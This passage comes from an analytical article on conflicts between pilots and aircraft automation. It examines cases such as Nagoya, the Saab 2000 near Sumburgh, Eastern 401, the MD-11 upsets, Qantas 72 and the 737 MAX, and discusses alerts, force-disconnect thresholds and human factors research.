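A mode annunciator works because designers have given the autopilot a limited number of modes. A controller that learns its behaviour from data may not have modes that match goals a pilot would recognise. Analysts could not then list its states as in the Nagoya example, and pilots might learn little from a display about what the controller would do next.

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes a related danger in highly autonomous systems. A system may act correctly according to its model of the world when that model does not match its situation. If the system also has a lot of authority and gives little feedback, people may discover the error only from its effects. This can also happen with conventional automation, as at Nagoya, where the autopilots correctly flew a go-around that the crew did not want.

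For learned automation, a display could show the predicted flight path and how certain the prediction is, instead of naming a mode. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend continuous displays for complex, uncertain situations, and advise showing current data alongside past values and future expectations. A pilot would also need a way to change the system's target without understanding how it learned to reach it. Innaxis' *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) groups observability, directability and predictability together in its work on AI-based assistants.

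EASA has started to turn similar ideas into regulation. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes two kinds of human–AI teaming. In "cooperation", the system helps a person achieve their own goal, under a division of tasks agreed beforehand. In "collaboration", the person and the system work towards a common goal, share an understanding of the situation and can reassign tasks as they go. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering both systems that assist people and systems that team with them.

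Cooperation makes an authority conflict easier to recognise, because the system's actions can be judged against the pilot's goal. Collaboration is riskier because tasks can pass between the pilot and the system during a flight, so the crew has to know who is controlling the elevator and the stabiliser at each moment, as well as where the aircraft is going.

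## Do crews notice that the autopilot is opposing them?

An alert can replace automatic disconnection only if a crew struggling with the controls notices it, works out what it means and switches the autopilot off. In most of the known conflicts, the pilots could tell that something was wrong but did not realize that the autopilot was causing it.

France's Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents reported in January 1995 on seven accidents and incidents in which a pilot had acted against an automatic system or a flight director. The pilot flying did not always know about the conflict, and the other pilot, even an instructor, could miss it too. Some crews noticed that the aircraft was out of trim or had the wrong thrust, but lost time because they could not explain it. The bureau suggested disconnecting the automation in such cases, giving the crew a clear message or alarm, or both. It offered no evidence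 that an alarm alone would be enough.

### The sound that Airbus removed

The crew at Nagoya noticed the mode change almost at once. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the captain exclaimed about a second after the first officer triggered the go lever, apparently because he saw the display change. Three seconds later a warning sounded because the automatic landing capability had changed, but no such warning sounded when the stabiliser moved.

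The A300-600R had two stabiliser position indicators and two trim wheels, all on the pedestal between the pilots. The wheels had white stripes and turned whenever the stabiliser moved. But a pilot watching the runway or the flight displays might not see them, and on this night approach the cockpit was dark. The NTSB (1994) described the wheel's movement as "essentially silent". The aircraft also signalled trim motion with a sound, the "whooler", when a pilot held down the electric trim switch, but not when the autopilot was trimming.

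Airbus originally designed the whooler to sound in both cases. When the UK Civil Aviation Authority evaluated the aircraft, it asked Airbus to reduce the sound's "excessive operation" during the flare of an automatic landing, when the nose comes up just before touchdown and the stabiliser trims at its high rate. Airbus instead removed the sound whenever an autopilot was in command. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, which got this account from British investigators, concluded that Airbus had not sufficiently studied whether to keep the sound or replace it.

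The UK authority's complaint was reasonable, because pilots learn to ignore a warning that sounds during normal landings. A short delay might have solved the problem. The commission later recommended studying an alert for when the stabiliser was close to an out-of-trim position or had been moving for more than a certain time. With a five-second delay, such an alert would have sounded at Nagoya at about 11:14:23, while the captain was telling the first officer to push and about 14 seconds before the stabiliser reached its nose-up limit.

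The commission thought that a continuous sound would have led the crew to suspect a problem and check the automatic system. That seems likely, but pilots also knew the original whooler as the sound of their own trim switch, which limited its value as a warning of a conflict. The first officer pressed that switch at 11:14:20. If the whooler had started three seconds later, he could have taken it as proof that the switch was working. A different sound for the autopilot's trimming would have avoided this confusion.

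### What the Saab crew saw and remembered

The Saab 2000 near Sumburgh had the kind of warnings that the A300 lacked:

- The letters "AP" at the top of each pilot's main display were green while the autopilot was engaged. They would have turned white if it had disengaged.
- A flashing "P" for pitch or "R" for roll appeared on the same display when a pilot overpowered the autopilot.
- After ten seconds of continuous override, a message reading "AP PITCH MISTRIM" or "AP ROLL MISTRIM" appeared on another display, with a flashing amber light and a single chime.

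The flight recorder logged the roll caution as the aircraft climbed through 2,100 feet, and the pitch caution between 8 and 16 seconds later. The roll caution stayed on for two and a half minutes, and the pitch caution was on for most of that time. Inspectors later reproduced the alerts on the ground, so the warning system was working.

The commander told the AAIB that he did not remember seeing or hearing any of these cautions, and he did not know what the "P" meant. The co-pilot did not remember the caution messages either, but she remembered seeing letters, either "PB" or "PR". She knew what "P" and "R" stood for. The display has no "B", but she wondered whether the "B" meant that the flight controls were running their built-in test, which normally happens when the system powers up.

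The AAIB thought the commander had probably missed the cautions because of cognitive tunnelling. Under stress, people may focus on a few prominent or expected pieces of information and take in only what fits their existing view. They can also miss sounds, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. SHK instead blamed the crew's insufficient knowledge of the aircraft.

The interviews support both explanations. Tunnelling may explain why the commander missed the chimes, but he would not have understood the "P" even if he had looked at it. The co-pilot saw the letters and considered the wrong explanation. Their memories are weak evidence, though, because both pilots were wrong about much of the flight, and a pilot can notice a chime and later forget it.

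The aircraft's manual said that the letters meant a mistrim, but not that a pilot's own force on the controls could cause them, and it had no checklist for the flashing letters. The FAA told the AAIB that it did not think the Saab's pitch mistrim alerts would count as an "appropriate alert" under FAA guidance. The case therefore doesn't show whether a clearer alert would have worked.

The disconnection tone that both pilots remembered probably never sounded. It continues until a pilot presses a disconnect button, so to silence it they would have had to press the button they needed for disconnecting the autopilot.

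The airline later made it standard practice for the pilot flying to press the autopilot disconnect button whenever the autopilot disconnects, even automatically, according to the AAIB's summary of the safety action. The pilot flying also announces the disconnection, and the other pilot checks the indications. This practice could have ended the conflict near Sumburgh within seconds, because the commander believed the autopilot was already off and would therefore have pressed the button.

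Another Saab 2000 crew did respond to a mistrim indication, near Manchester in November 2015. According to the AAIB, the pilots had already noticed that their aircraft was flying in an unusual attitude when a roll mistrim indication came on. They then disconnected the autopilot and returned to level flight. However, they do not seem to have been fighting the autopilot.

The Fokker 70 and 100 had an audible out-of-trim alert for crews who overrode the autopilot in pitch, yet crews still overpowered the autopilot in at least ten reported events. Nobody knows how many other conflicts the alert ended before they became serious enough to report.

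### Why a stiff column is a poor clue

A pilot who overpowers an autopilot feels resistance immediately, but it feels like a control fault. The AAIB explains that in an aircraft with purely mechanical controls, a jammed control resists movement, while a broken linkage lets the control move without its usual resistance. An opposing autopilot resembles a jam because it makes the column stiff and keeps the aircraft from responding as expected. Pilots seldom overpower an autopilot on purpose, so they have little chance to learn the difference.

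On the Saab, the commander was also overpowering the autopilot in roll, which took about 50 pounds of extra force. The two columns were connected, so once the co-pilot joined in, the commander felt her inputs as well as the autopilot's. He described the aircraft as "lurching oddly".

Lightning made damage a natural explanation for the stiff column. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 5% chance that lightning has damaged the controls and a 1% chance that the autopilot is still on, and that either would make the column stiff. When the column turns out to be stiff, the pilot should still consider damage five times as likely as the autopilot. The pilot is reasoning correctly from mistaken initial estimates, and pulling harder doesn't help distinguish the two causes.

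The commander's assumption that lightning would disconnect the autopilot came from the Saab 340, but lightning did not reliably do so even on that type. Saab had 13 reports of lightning strikes on the Saab 340. In one, the autopilot disengaged, and in five others the aircraft lost electrical generation, which might have disengaged it. None of the three reports for the Saab 2000 mentioned a disengagement. Saab's collection of reports is incomplete because operators did not have to submit them.

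Pilots can identify the source of an opposing force much more easily when only one system could be producing it. On 13 September 1993, a Boeing 747-400 was landing at Tahiti when its autothrottle began an automatic go-around. The co-pilot, who was flying, held the thrust levers at idle and felt them pulling forward. He understood enough to try to disconnect the autothrottle, but could not find the button, which was on the levers. The captain had read the mode change aloud without discussing what it meant, and the co-pilot did not tell him that the levers were pulling. Two seconds before touchdown, one lever slipped from the co-pilot's hand and its engine went to full thrust. According to the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents, neither pilot noticed this until the aircraft had come to rest in the lagoon. Nobody was hurt.

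### How well pilots follow the modes

Experiments on mode awareness help explain why crews do not work out the cause from their displays. In full-mission simulations of the Airbus A320, which had newer displays, Sarter and Woods found that pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation. They also found more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all.

In a later experiment, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulator scenario with difficult automation events while researchers tracked their eyes. The pilots watched speed, height and other basic flight data far more than the mode displays. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Björklund and colleagues similarly reported in 2006 that crews had several ways of keeping track of the autopilot and relied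 little on the mode annunciator.

Looking at the annunciator more often would solve only part of the problem. The captain at Nagoya read the mode correctly but still did not recognize the danger. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot can look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. A pilot can also know something without having looked directly at the display.

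A simulator test with ten general aviation pilots separated noticing a conflict from understanding it. The researchers built three conflicts with the automation into the flight:

| Conflict | Pilots who noticed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 10 | It led to a potential collision with another aircraft |
| Second | 10 of 10 | Three pilots did not manage it correctly |
| Third | 10 of 10 | Only one pilot reported understanding what the autopilot was doing |

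The third result most closely resembles the Saab incident. All ten pilots knew that something was wrong, but nine could not say why. An alert that indicated only that something was wrong would have added nothing for them, although ten is a small sample and these were not airline crews.

### How often pilots miss an alarm

In its report on the Saab, the AAIB relied on an experiment that Dehais and colleagues published in 2013. They put 28 pilots in a full-motion simulator and let them practise landings. The pilots then learned to expect one of five events, such as an engine failure or a landing gear failure, and saw and heard the warnings for each. Every pilot got the landing gear failure, and half also had to cope with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, which raised their workload.

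All 14 pilots without windshear noticed the audible gear warning, but eight of the 14 with windshear (57%) missed it. If windshear had made no difference, the chance of all eight misses falling in that group would be about one in a thousand, so the effect is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because with only 14 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate with windshear runs from about 29% to 82%.

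Laboratory work also suggests that a demanding task can keep people from noticing a signal, at least when the task is visual. *The unnoticed zoo*, a study of unnoticed sounds in music, describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which people did a visual task while a brief tone played. When the task was easy, 21 of 28 people reported the tone, but only seven did when it was demanding. Murphy and colleagues ran four experiments with a listening task instead and did not find the effect. Flying an approach by hand is mostly visual work, so Macdonald and Lavie's finding is more relevant to a pilot fighting the controls than to one busy with the radio.

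Inattention is only one reason why pilots fail to respond to a warning. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* lists two others. Pilots learn to distrust a warning that often gives false alarms, and an unpleasant sound adds stress, so many pilots try to silence it before working out what it means. The UK authority's complaint about the whooler was essentially about the first problem.

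*Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* (2025) treats the effect as established, citing evidence of missed alarms from real flights as well as simulators. It attributes them to limited mental capacity under heavy load. The study tested whether memory training combined with mild electrical stimulation of the brain could make people better at detecting alarms, which suggests that the problem is hard to solve by making alarms louder.

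### Sound, light, touch and text

| Signal | Main advantage | Main weakness in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Reaches pilots wherever they are looking, and they react faster than to a visual signal | Pilots may not hear it when heavily loaded |
| Light or symbol | Can stay on for as long as the conflict lasts | Someone has to look at it and know what it means |
| Touch | Reaches the pilot without using eyes or ears | Plain resistance feels like a jammed control |
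| Text | Can state the cause and the remedy | Someone has to find time to read it |

Touch may be the most underused way to alert pilots. In a 1999 simulator study, Sklar and Sarter compared visual cues, vibrations and both together as signals of unexpected mode changes. Pilots detected more of the changes, and responded faster, when they received vibrations. Other visual tasks did not make the vibrations less effective. A distinctive vibration could therefore alert a pilot who is watching the flight path, although Sklar and Sarter did not test it on pilots who were already pulling hard on a control column.

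A vibration can convey little information, so it would have to direct the pilot to a short message. The Saab's message included "AP", but "mistrim" describes a symptom that a damaged control could also produce. "Autopilot engaged: disconnect" would correct the crew's belief that the autopilot was off and give them the action to take. A pilot might still not believe it, since both Saab pilots were sure they had heard the autopilot disconnect.

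### What a failure rate would mean

The rate at which crews miss override alerts could be higher or lower than 57%. An override alert concerns the control in the pilots' hands, so it may be easier to notice than the gear warning, which had nothing to do with their immediate problem. But the simulator probably made the gear warning easier to notice than it would be in flight, because the pilots had just seen and heard it, knew that some failure was coming, and were in no danger.

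Jarvis (2017) observes in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that most research has also studied individual pilots who were flying. An airliner has a second pilot who should have more attention to spare, but in the Saab the co-pilot was soon making a distress call and pulling on the column too.

Repeating an alarm may help less than one would expect, because a pilot who is too absorbed to hear one chime is likely to be just as absorbed when the next one sounds. The Saab crew's alarm chimed repeatedly, and they remembered none of the chimes. If a pilot had an independent 57% chance of missing each chime, the pilot would miss three in a row only 19% of the time and five in a row 6% of the time. Because the chances are not independent, the true figures are probably higher.

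Of 558 reports mentioning automation that American airline crews filed with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012, 234 described pilots being surprised by the automation. This shows that surprises are common, but incident reports cannot establish how often an alert ended a conflict early.

A manufacturer could test directly how often crews fail to respond to the alert, and EASA's conditions for accepting an alert seem to call for such a test. The crews would have to believe that the autopilot was off and be surprised by the conflict, so each crew could take part only once. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in twenty would fail to respond, the manufacturer would need to test 59 crews and have all of them notice the alert and disconnect the autopilot in time. If any crew failed, the manufacturer would have to test more.

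## What does automatic disconnection cost?

A force disconnect works even if a stressed crew misses an alert. But it can leave pilots flying an aircraft they did not mean to take over, or cause a jolt as they take control. If the autopilot only partly releases control, the crew may not notice.

### Eastern 401 and a mode that dropped out

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, was flying level at 2,000 feet near Miami on autopilot. The crew were trying to find out why a landing gear light had not come on. The captain apparently leaned on the control column as he turned to speak to the flight engineer. On the L-1011, a light force on the column released altitude hold but left the autopilot engaged, and the aircraft began a slow descent. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft had lost 250 feet, but nobody reacted. The aircraft crashed in the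 Everglades, and 101 people died.

The NTSB's 1973 report attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes, while the light distracted them. It also found that the two autopilot computers had different thresholds, 15 and 20 pounds. A force between the two could release altitude hold while the first officer's display still showed it engaged.

A complete disconnection might have been safer. Under the current American rule, it would have set off a warning unlike any other sound in the cockpit, and the FAA advises that this warning should continue until a pilot responds. A mode change gets a weaker signal. In the same guidance, the FAA reserves sounds for special cases, although it acknowledges that a change on the mode annunciator may not be enough to get a busy crew's attention.

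### The MD-11 that was already levelling off

The American Airlines MD-11 that pitched up in July 1996 had started to level off by itself before the crew intervened. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), the first officer turned a thumbwheel seven times to slow the descent. Each turn cancelled the autopilot's altitude capture, which could not resume until the wheel had been still for two seconds, so the crew's attempts to level off prevented the autopilot from doing it. The airline's operations and training staff did not know about this two-second delay.

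The captain then pulled on the column and disconnected the autopilot. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, explained the resulting jolt in a letter to operators, which Japan's transport safety board (JTSB) keeps with a later accident report. The MD-11 has four elevator surfaces, and the engaged autopilot drove only the right inboard one. The other three normally followed it through cables. When the captain pulled, those three began to move nose-up while the autopilot held the right inboard surface in place. Once the autopilot disconnected, that surface also moved rapidly in the direction of the pull.

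A computer simulation reproduced the pitch-up and showed that the elevators' response was the only cause. But the captain disconnected the autopilot manually, with the right button, and the harm came from pulling on the column first.

### Japan Airlines 706

Eleven months later, the autopilot on another MD-11 disconnected automatically. Japan Airlines flight 706 was descending towards Nagoya on 8 June 1997 with 180 people aboard. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's accident report, *航空事故調査報告書* (1999), lists 12 people injured, four of them seriously. One flight attendant died of her injuries in February 1999, according to the NTSB.

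The captain had set the autopilot to hold 350 knots. At about 17,000 feet a tailwind weakened quickly, raising the airspeed. The autopilot responded slowly because it used a smoothed airspeed reading that lagged behind the actual airspeed, and because in this mode it could change the load factor by only 0.07g.

The commission's analysis, also published by the JTSB, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
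|---|---|
| 19:48:15 | Speed passes 350 knots; the captain begins to pull |
| 19:48:21 | The speed brakes begin to extend |
| 19:48:24 | Speed passes the 365-knot operating limit |
| 19:48:25 | Speed peaks at 368 knots |
| 19:48:26 | The recorder shows the autopilot off; load factor reaches 2.8g |
| 19:48:28 | Load factor falls to −0.5g |
| 19:48:41 | The crew re-engages an autopilot; the pitching begins to settle |

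On this account, the captain and the autopilot were both acting to control the same excess speed, but the captain was raising the nose more sharply than the autopilot's load-factor limit allowed. As the captain pulled, the autopilot moved its elevator nose-down to stay within that limit. A monitor compared that elevator's position with the autopilot's command and disconnected the autopilot when the difference became too large. In a McDonnell Douglas simulator, disconnection took about 50 pounds of force on the column.

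The monitor could not distinguish a pilot's pull from an autopilot fault. McDonnell Douglas had included automatic disconnection as a backup in case the autopilot ran away or the disconnect button failed. The company told pilots never to override the autopilot, but a pilot who did could trigger the automatic disconnection.

The disconnection released the fourth elevator, as on the American flight. It also removed the nose-down command that had been cancelling the nose-up effect of the speed brakes.

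The aircraft then pitched up and down five times in 15 seconds. The commission thought the captain's corrections had helped to sustain the motion. A pilot takes about 0.2 seconds to react, the elevator another 0.2 and the aircraft's pitch about 1.5:

0.2 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.9 seconds

Each oscillation lasted about three seconds, so a correction took effect more than half a cycle late. By then the nose was already moving back, and the correction pushed it further.

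The MD-11 has a system that steadies its pitch in manual flight, but it stops holding the attitude when a pilot applies more than about two pounds of force to the column. The best recovery was to relax the grip, or even let go, which few pilots would do instinctively after a violent pitch-up.

### Did the captain's pull cause the upset?

ALPA Japan, an association of pilots' unions, disputes the commission's account. In ALPA Japan's *Japan Airlines 706 Accident Investigation Report*, the captain says he never applied pressure to counteract the autopilot. The recorded force was about 10 pounds until 19:48:24, except for a moment at 21 pounds.

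The commission relied on a slightly later reading of 25 pounds, at 19:48:25 to 19:48:26. This was the most the equipment could record, so the real force may have been much higher. The two sets of figures are compatible. The dispute is about whether a strong pull started the upset or the aircraft began to pitch up first, which depends on the order of events within a second or two. The autopilot's status could reach the recorder up to a second late, and the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the upset.

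ALPA Japan (2014) also complained, unfairly, that the commission had ignored a temperature inversion, a layer of warmer air that can produce disturbed airflow. The commission described both the inversion and the windshear, and blamed the changing wind for the rise in speed. But it rejected vertical gusts as an important cause, because a calculation without them closely matched the recorded motion.

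Prosecutors charged the captain over the flight attendant's death and the injuries, but he was acquitted, and the verdict became final in January 2007. According to the unions' statement, ALPA Japan's *７０６便裁判 完全無罪判決確定* (2007), the Nagoya High Court accepted that force on the column had disconnected the autopilot, but found that prosecutors had not proved the force was deliberate. The court also found the link between the disconnection and the pitch-up unclear.

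The acquittal doesn't refute the commission, because a criminal conviction needs stronger proof than an accident investigator's finding of probable cause. McDonnell Douglas's simulator also produced load factors like the recorded ones when the monitor disconnected the autopilot. The commission's explanation therefore seems more likely, but the American flight is firmer evidence that pulling during a disconnection causes a jolt.

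### Recommendations A-99-41 to -43

In May 1999 the NTSB called the MD-11's autopilot design "not acceptable" and made three recommendations to the FAA about autopilot design:

- A-99-41: require changes to the MD-11 autopilot so that manual inputs do not cause upsets.
- A-99-42: review all existing airliner autopilots, and require changes to any that can cause such upsets.
- A-99-43: require all new airliner autopilots to prevent them.

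The NTSB said that an autopilot designed to disconnect whenever pilots applied force to the controls would have prevented both upsets. The MD-11's monitor responded to the elevator's position, and by the time it disconnected the autopilot, the pilot could be pulling very hard. A force sensor set at 25 pounds would have disconnected it at about half the force needed in the simulator, with less pull to move the elevators and jolt the aircraft.

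The Japanese commission also asked for a redesign. If that proved too difficult, it wanted Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, to consider an alert for pilots who were overriding the autopilot by mistake.

The FAA later told the AAIB that the incidents behind A-99-41 to -43 had led to improvements in the autopilot rule it adopted in 2006. That rule addressed A-99-43 most directly, since it applied mainly to new designs. The FAA was less successful in reviewing existing aircraft, as its survey before the rule left out the Saab 2000.

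### Where to set the threshold

If the force needed to disconnect the autopilot is set too low, a bump can disconnect it. The FAA's example of a force that should not do so is a pilot gently knocking the column while getting into or out of the seat. If the setting is too high, the autopilot resists a pilot who means to take over, and the pilot may be pushing or pulling hard when it disconnects.

| Aircraft or guidance | Force on the column | Effect |
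|---|---|---|
| L-1011, Eastern 401 | 15 or 20 pounds, depending on the computer | Releases altitude hold |
| FAA guide value for some aircraft, except on approach | 25 pounds | Disconnects the autopilot |
| Modified A300-600 | 33 pounds | Disconnects the autopilot above 400 feet |
| MD-11, in the simulator | About 50 pounds | Disconnects the autopilot through the elevator monitor |

Near the ground, where the FAA has accepted higher forces, pilots are more likely to have their hands on the controls, and they have less time to take over if the autopilot disconnects unexpectedly. An aircraft descending at 140 knots on a three-degree slope loses about 12 feet a second. If a bump to the controls disconnected the autopilot at 100 feet and the pilot took two seconds to respond, the aircraft would lose a quarter of its remaining height. In fog, the pilot might not yet be able to see enough to land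 by hand.

A high threshold is harder to justify in cruise. The NTSB warned that the MD-11's controls could be much lighter there than at lower speeds and altitudes, so the same pull could produce a more violent response.

### Ten seconds just below the threshold

A force threshold does nothing about a smaller push, even one that moves the elevator and lasts a long time.

Suppose an autopilot lets the pilot move the elevator at 20 pounds but disconnects only at 25. The pilot pushes with 24 pounds for ten seconds while autotrim moves the stabiliser nose-up at the average Nagoya rate, 7° in 18 seconds:

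7 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.39° a second

0.39 × 10 ≈ 3.9°

If the pilot then pushes a little harder, the autopilot disconnects with almost 4° of mistrim. At the two-to-one ratio assumed earlier, the pilot needs 7.8° of nose-down elevator to balance it, more than half of the 15° available. If the pilot lets go in surprise, the aircraft has a nose-up imbalance equivalent to 7.8° of elevator, nearly twice the estimated imbalance at Nagoya when the first officer disengaged the autopilots.

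Lowering the threshold to 20 pounds would close this gap but make accidental disconnections more likely. Stopping the trim from opposing the pilot, as the FAA's guidance advises, is a better solution because it prevents the mistrim without changing the threshold.

A faulty sensor can also produce a false signal below the threshold. In one investigation, the NTSB tested a contaminated force sensor that short-circuited intermittently. Several times, for up to a minute and a half, it sent signals too weak to disconnect the autopilot. The autopilot computer would have treated some of the sensor's false signals as valid commands.

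### The last 400 feet

The A300 modification of 1993 left a larger gap because it did not work below 400 feet. The NTSB feared that what it called "runaway trim" could still lead to a stall or a nose-down landing. If a pilot on a three-degree path at 140 knots started pushing the control column forward at 400 feet, and the stabiliser moved at the same rate as at Nagoya, it would reach full nose-up by about 180 feet. Full thrust for a go-around would then raise the nose further, leaving the crew very little height in which to recover.

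Accidental disconnections during an automatic landing are worth preventing, but that doesn't require the trim to act against the pilot. The autopilot could have stayed engaged below 400 feet while a cut-out stopped the stabiliser from moving against a sustained push. Some autopilots trim nose-up before touchdown to help with the flare, so the cut-out would have to act only when a pilot opposed the trim. The pilot would still have felt resistance, but pushing would not have built up a mistrim.

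### Warning the crew before the jolt

An autopilot can also disconnect when nobody is touching the controls. It may have been compensating for ice on one wing, a fuel imbalance or unequal thrust, and be close to the limit of its authority. If it then disconnects, the aircraft can roll or pitch before the pilots are ready. The FAA says such situations have led to loss of control.

Its guidance is that the autopilot should preferably stay engaged while the aircraft is out of trim. If the design disconnects the autopilot automatically for excessive mistrim, the alert before the disconnection ("bark before bite") should give the crew time to disconnect it themselves.

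A force disconnect cannot give much advance warning, because it is meant to act as soon as the pilot pushes hard enough. Waiting for an alert to finish would give the trim more time to move and the pilot more time to push harder. Advance warning is also less necessary in this case, since the pilot is already holding the controls. It is more useful for a mistrim that develops while the pilots' hands are off the controls.

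### Which costs belong to disconnection

Better design could remove much of the harm in these cases while keeping the force disconnect. On Eastern 401, the main design problem was a weak and possibly contradictory signal that altitude hold had disengaged. The MD-11s jolted because the design let the pilot's force build up against an engaged autopilot. The mistrim at forces below the disconnect threshold comes from the trim logic.

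Any disconnection threshold low enough to be useful will sometimes disconnect an autopilot that the crew wanted to keep. Even when the disconnection is justified, a pilot has to fly by hand immediately, perhaps while still confused about what went wrong. The oscillations on Japan Airlines 706 show that manual flying can go badly even after the conflict with the autopilot has ended.

Training can reduce the second drawback, but the airline's simulator exercises had not covered disconnections caused by overriding the autopilot, because pilots were forbidden to do so. The commission recommended that pilots practise this situation unless Boeing changed the design, including the control inputs that would stop the pitching and those that would keep it going.

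## Who is right when pilot and automation disagree?

A force disconnect gives control to the pilot, which helps only if the pilot is likely enough to be right or does little enough harm when wrong. Investigators have documented accidents in which the pilot was right and others in which the automation was. On Qantas flight 72 and two Boeing 737 MAX flights, automation lowered the nose because of false data, and the pilots were right to pull back. On Colgan Air flight 3407, the captain pulled back against a safety device that was correctly lowering the nose.

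In all four cases the autopilot was off. The pilots were opposing flight-control functions that work during manual flight, so pressing the autopilot disconnect button would not have helped.

### Qantas 72 and the false angle of attack

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief bursts of wrong values. *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) reports that the autopilot disconnected within seconds and the captain flew by hand for all but 15 seconds of the next two minutes. Then the flight control computers moved the elevators 10° nose-down. The captain pulled back immediately, but his sidestick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

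The aircraft lost 690 feet before the pilot brought it back to its cruising altitude. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors. Its computers normally used the average of the first two and compared all three to catch errors. If either of the first two differed too much from the median of the three, the computers held the last good figure for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings without comparing them.

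On Qantas 72, one false spike started the 1.2-second hold and another was present when it ended. In the simulation that matched the recorded elevator movement, the first sensor's reading was 50.6° and the second's was 2.3°, so the computers used

(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 26°

The stall protection responded with 4° of nose-down elevator. Another function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°.

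Taking the middle of the three values would have ignored the spike. Airbus had used an average because the second and third sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even if the left sensor was accurate.

The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and Airbus redesigned the calculation. The ATSB thought the flaw was very unlikely to have caused the loss of an aircraft, because the elevator command was already close to the largest possible and lasted less than two seconds, and because the stall protection had a built-in delay below 500 feet. Injuries depended heavily on seat belts. Among people whose seat belt use the ATSB could establish, 7% of those wearing one needed hospital treatment, compared with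 32% of those seated without one.

### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing therefore added a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser nose-down at high angles of attack so that the pilot had to pull harder. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up.

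The original version worked like this:

1. MCAS used the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27° a second. At low speed it could move it by up to 2.5°, which took about nine seconds.
3. The pilot could override this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
4. Releasing the trim switches reset MCAS.
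5. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again by a full increment, regardless of its current position.

If a sensor was stuck at a high reading, each attempt by the crew to trim the aircraft started another activation cycle. A crew that never used the trim switches would have faced only one activation.

Suppose a crew lets each activation finish and then trims back r degrees. After n cycles, the mistrim in degrees is

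n × (2.5 − r)

If the crew trims back 1.5° each time, the mistrim reaches 4° after four cycles. The four cycles take about 80 seconds if the pilots' switches move the stabiliser as fast as MCAS does. The pilot would then need 8° of nose-up elevator to compensate, at the two-to-one ratio assumed earlier for the A300.

MCAS therefore built up a mistrim in steps, much as the autotrim at Nagoya had done continuously. A crew could stop it with two cutout switches between the seats, which disabled the electric trim, but then had to turn a trim wheel by hand. The FAA later required tests of the force needed to turn the wheel, because of concern about how much it had taken in the accidents.

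### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The day before the first crash, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that was 21° out of alignment, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The crew regained control with help from a third pilot travelling with them. The flight recorder showed that they had used the cutout switches.

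On 29 October 2018, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610 and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The FAA concluded from the Bali flight that an average crew "with no prior awareness" could diagnose the failure and deal with it. The flight was weak evidence because it involved only one crew, and they had an extra pilot to help. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

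Recorder data from both flights showed that the crews could not manage the stabiliser movement along with the many warnings that the failed sensor set off. The FAA's account of the Ethiopian crash is provisional because it relied on preliminary and interim reports.

Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, according to the Indonesian investigators' report as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The investigators criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS. They also blamed the airline and the crew, though the pilots were right that the nose should not go down.

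These crashes are also evidence against relying on a procedure. The FAA now wanted safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not to depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. It approved this redesign in November 2020:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two; MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Activations | Another after each use of the pilot's trim switches | One each time the angle of attack becomes high |
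| Limit on stabiliser movement | Up to 2.5° per activation, with no overall limit | Up to 2.5° in total, stopping while the column can still control the aircraft's pitch |

The redesigned MCAS would not have acted on the Lion Air sensor's reading, which was wrong by nearly four times the new 5.5° limit. With two sensors, the computers can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so they switch MCAS off. Doing this has little downside. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* calls the function good to have but not necessary for flying the aircraft, and tests confirmed that the MAX's basic stall behaviour met the rules without it.

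### Colgan 3407 and the stick pusher

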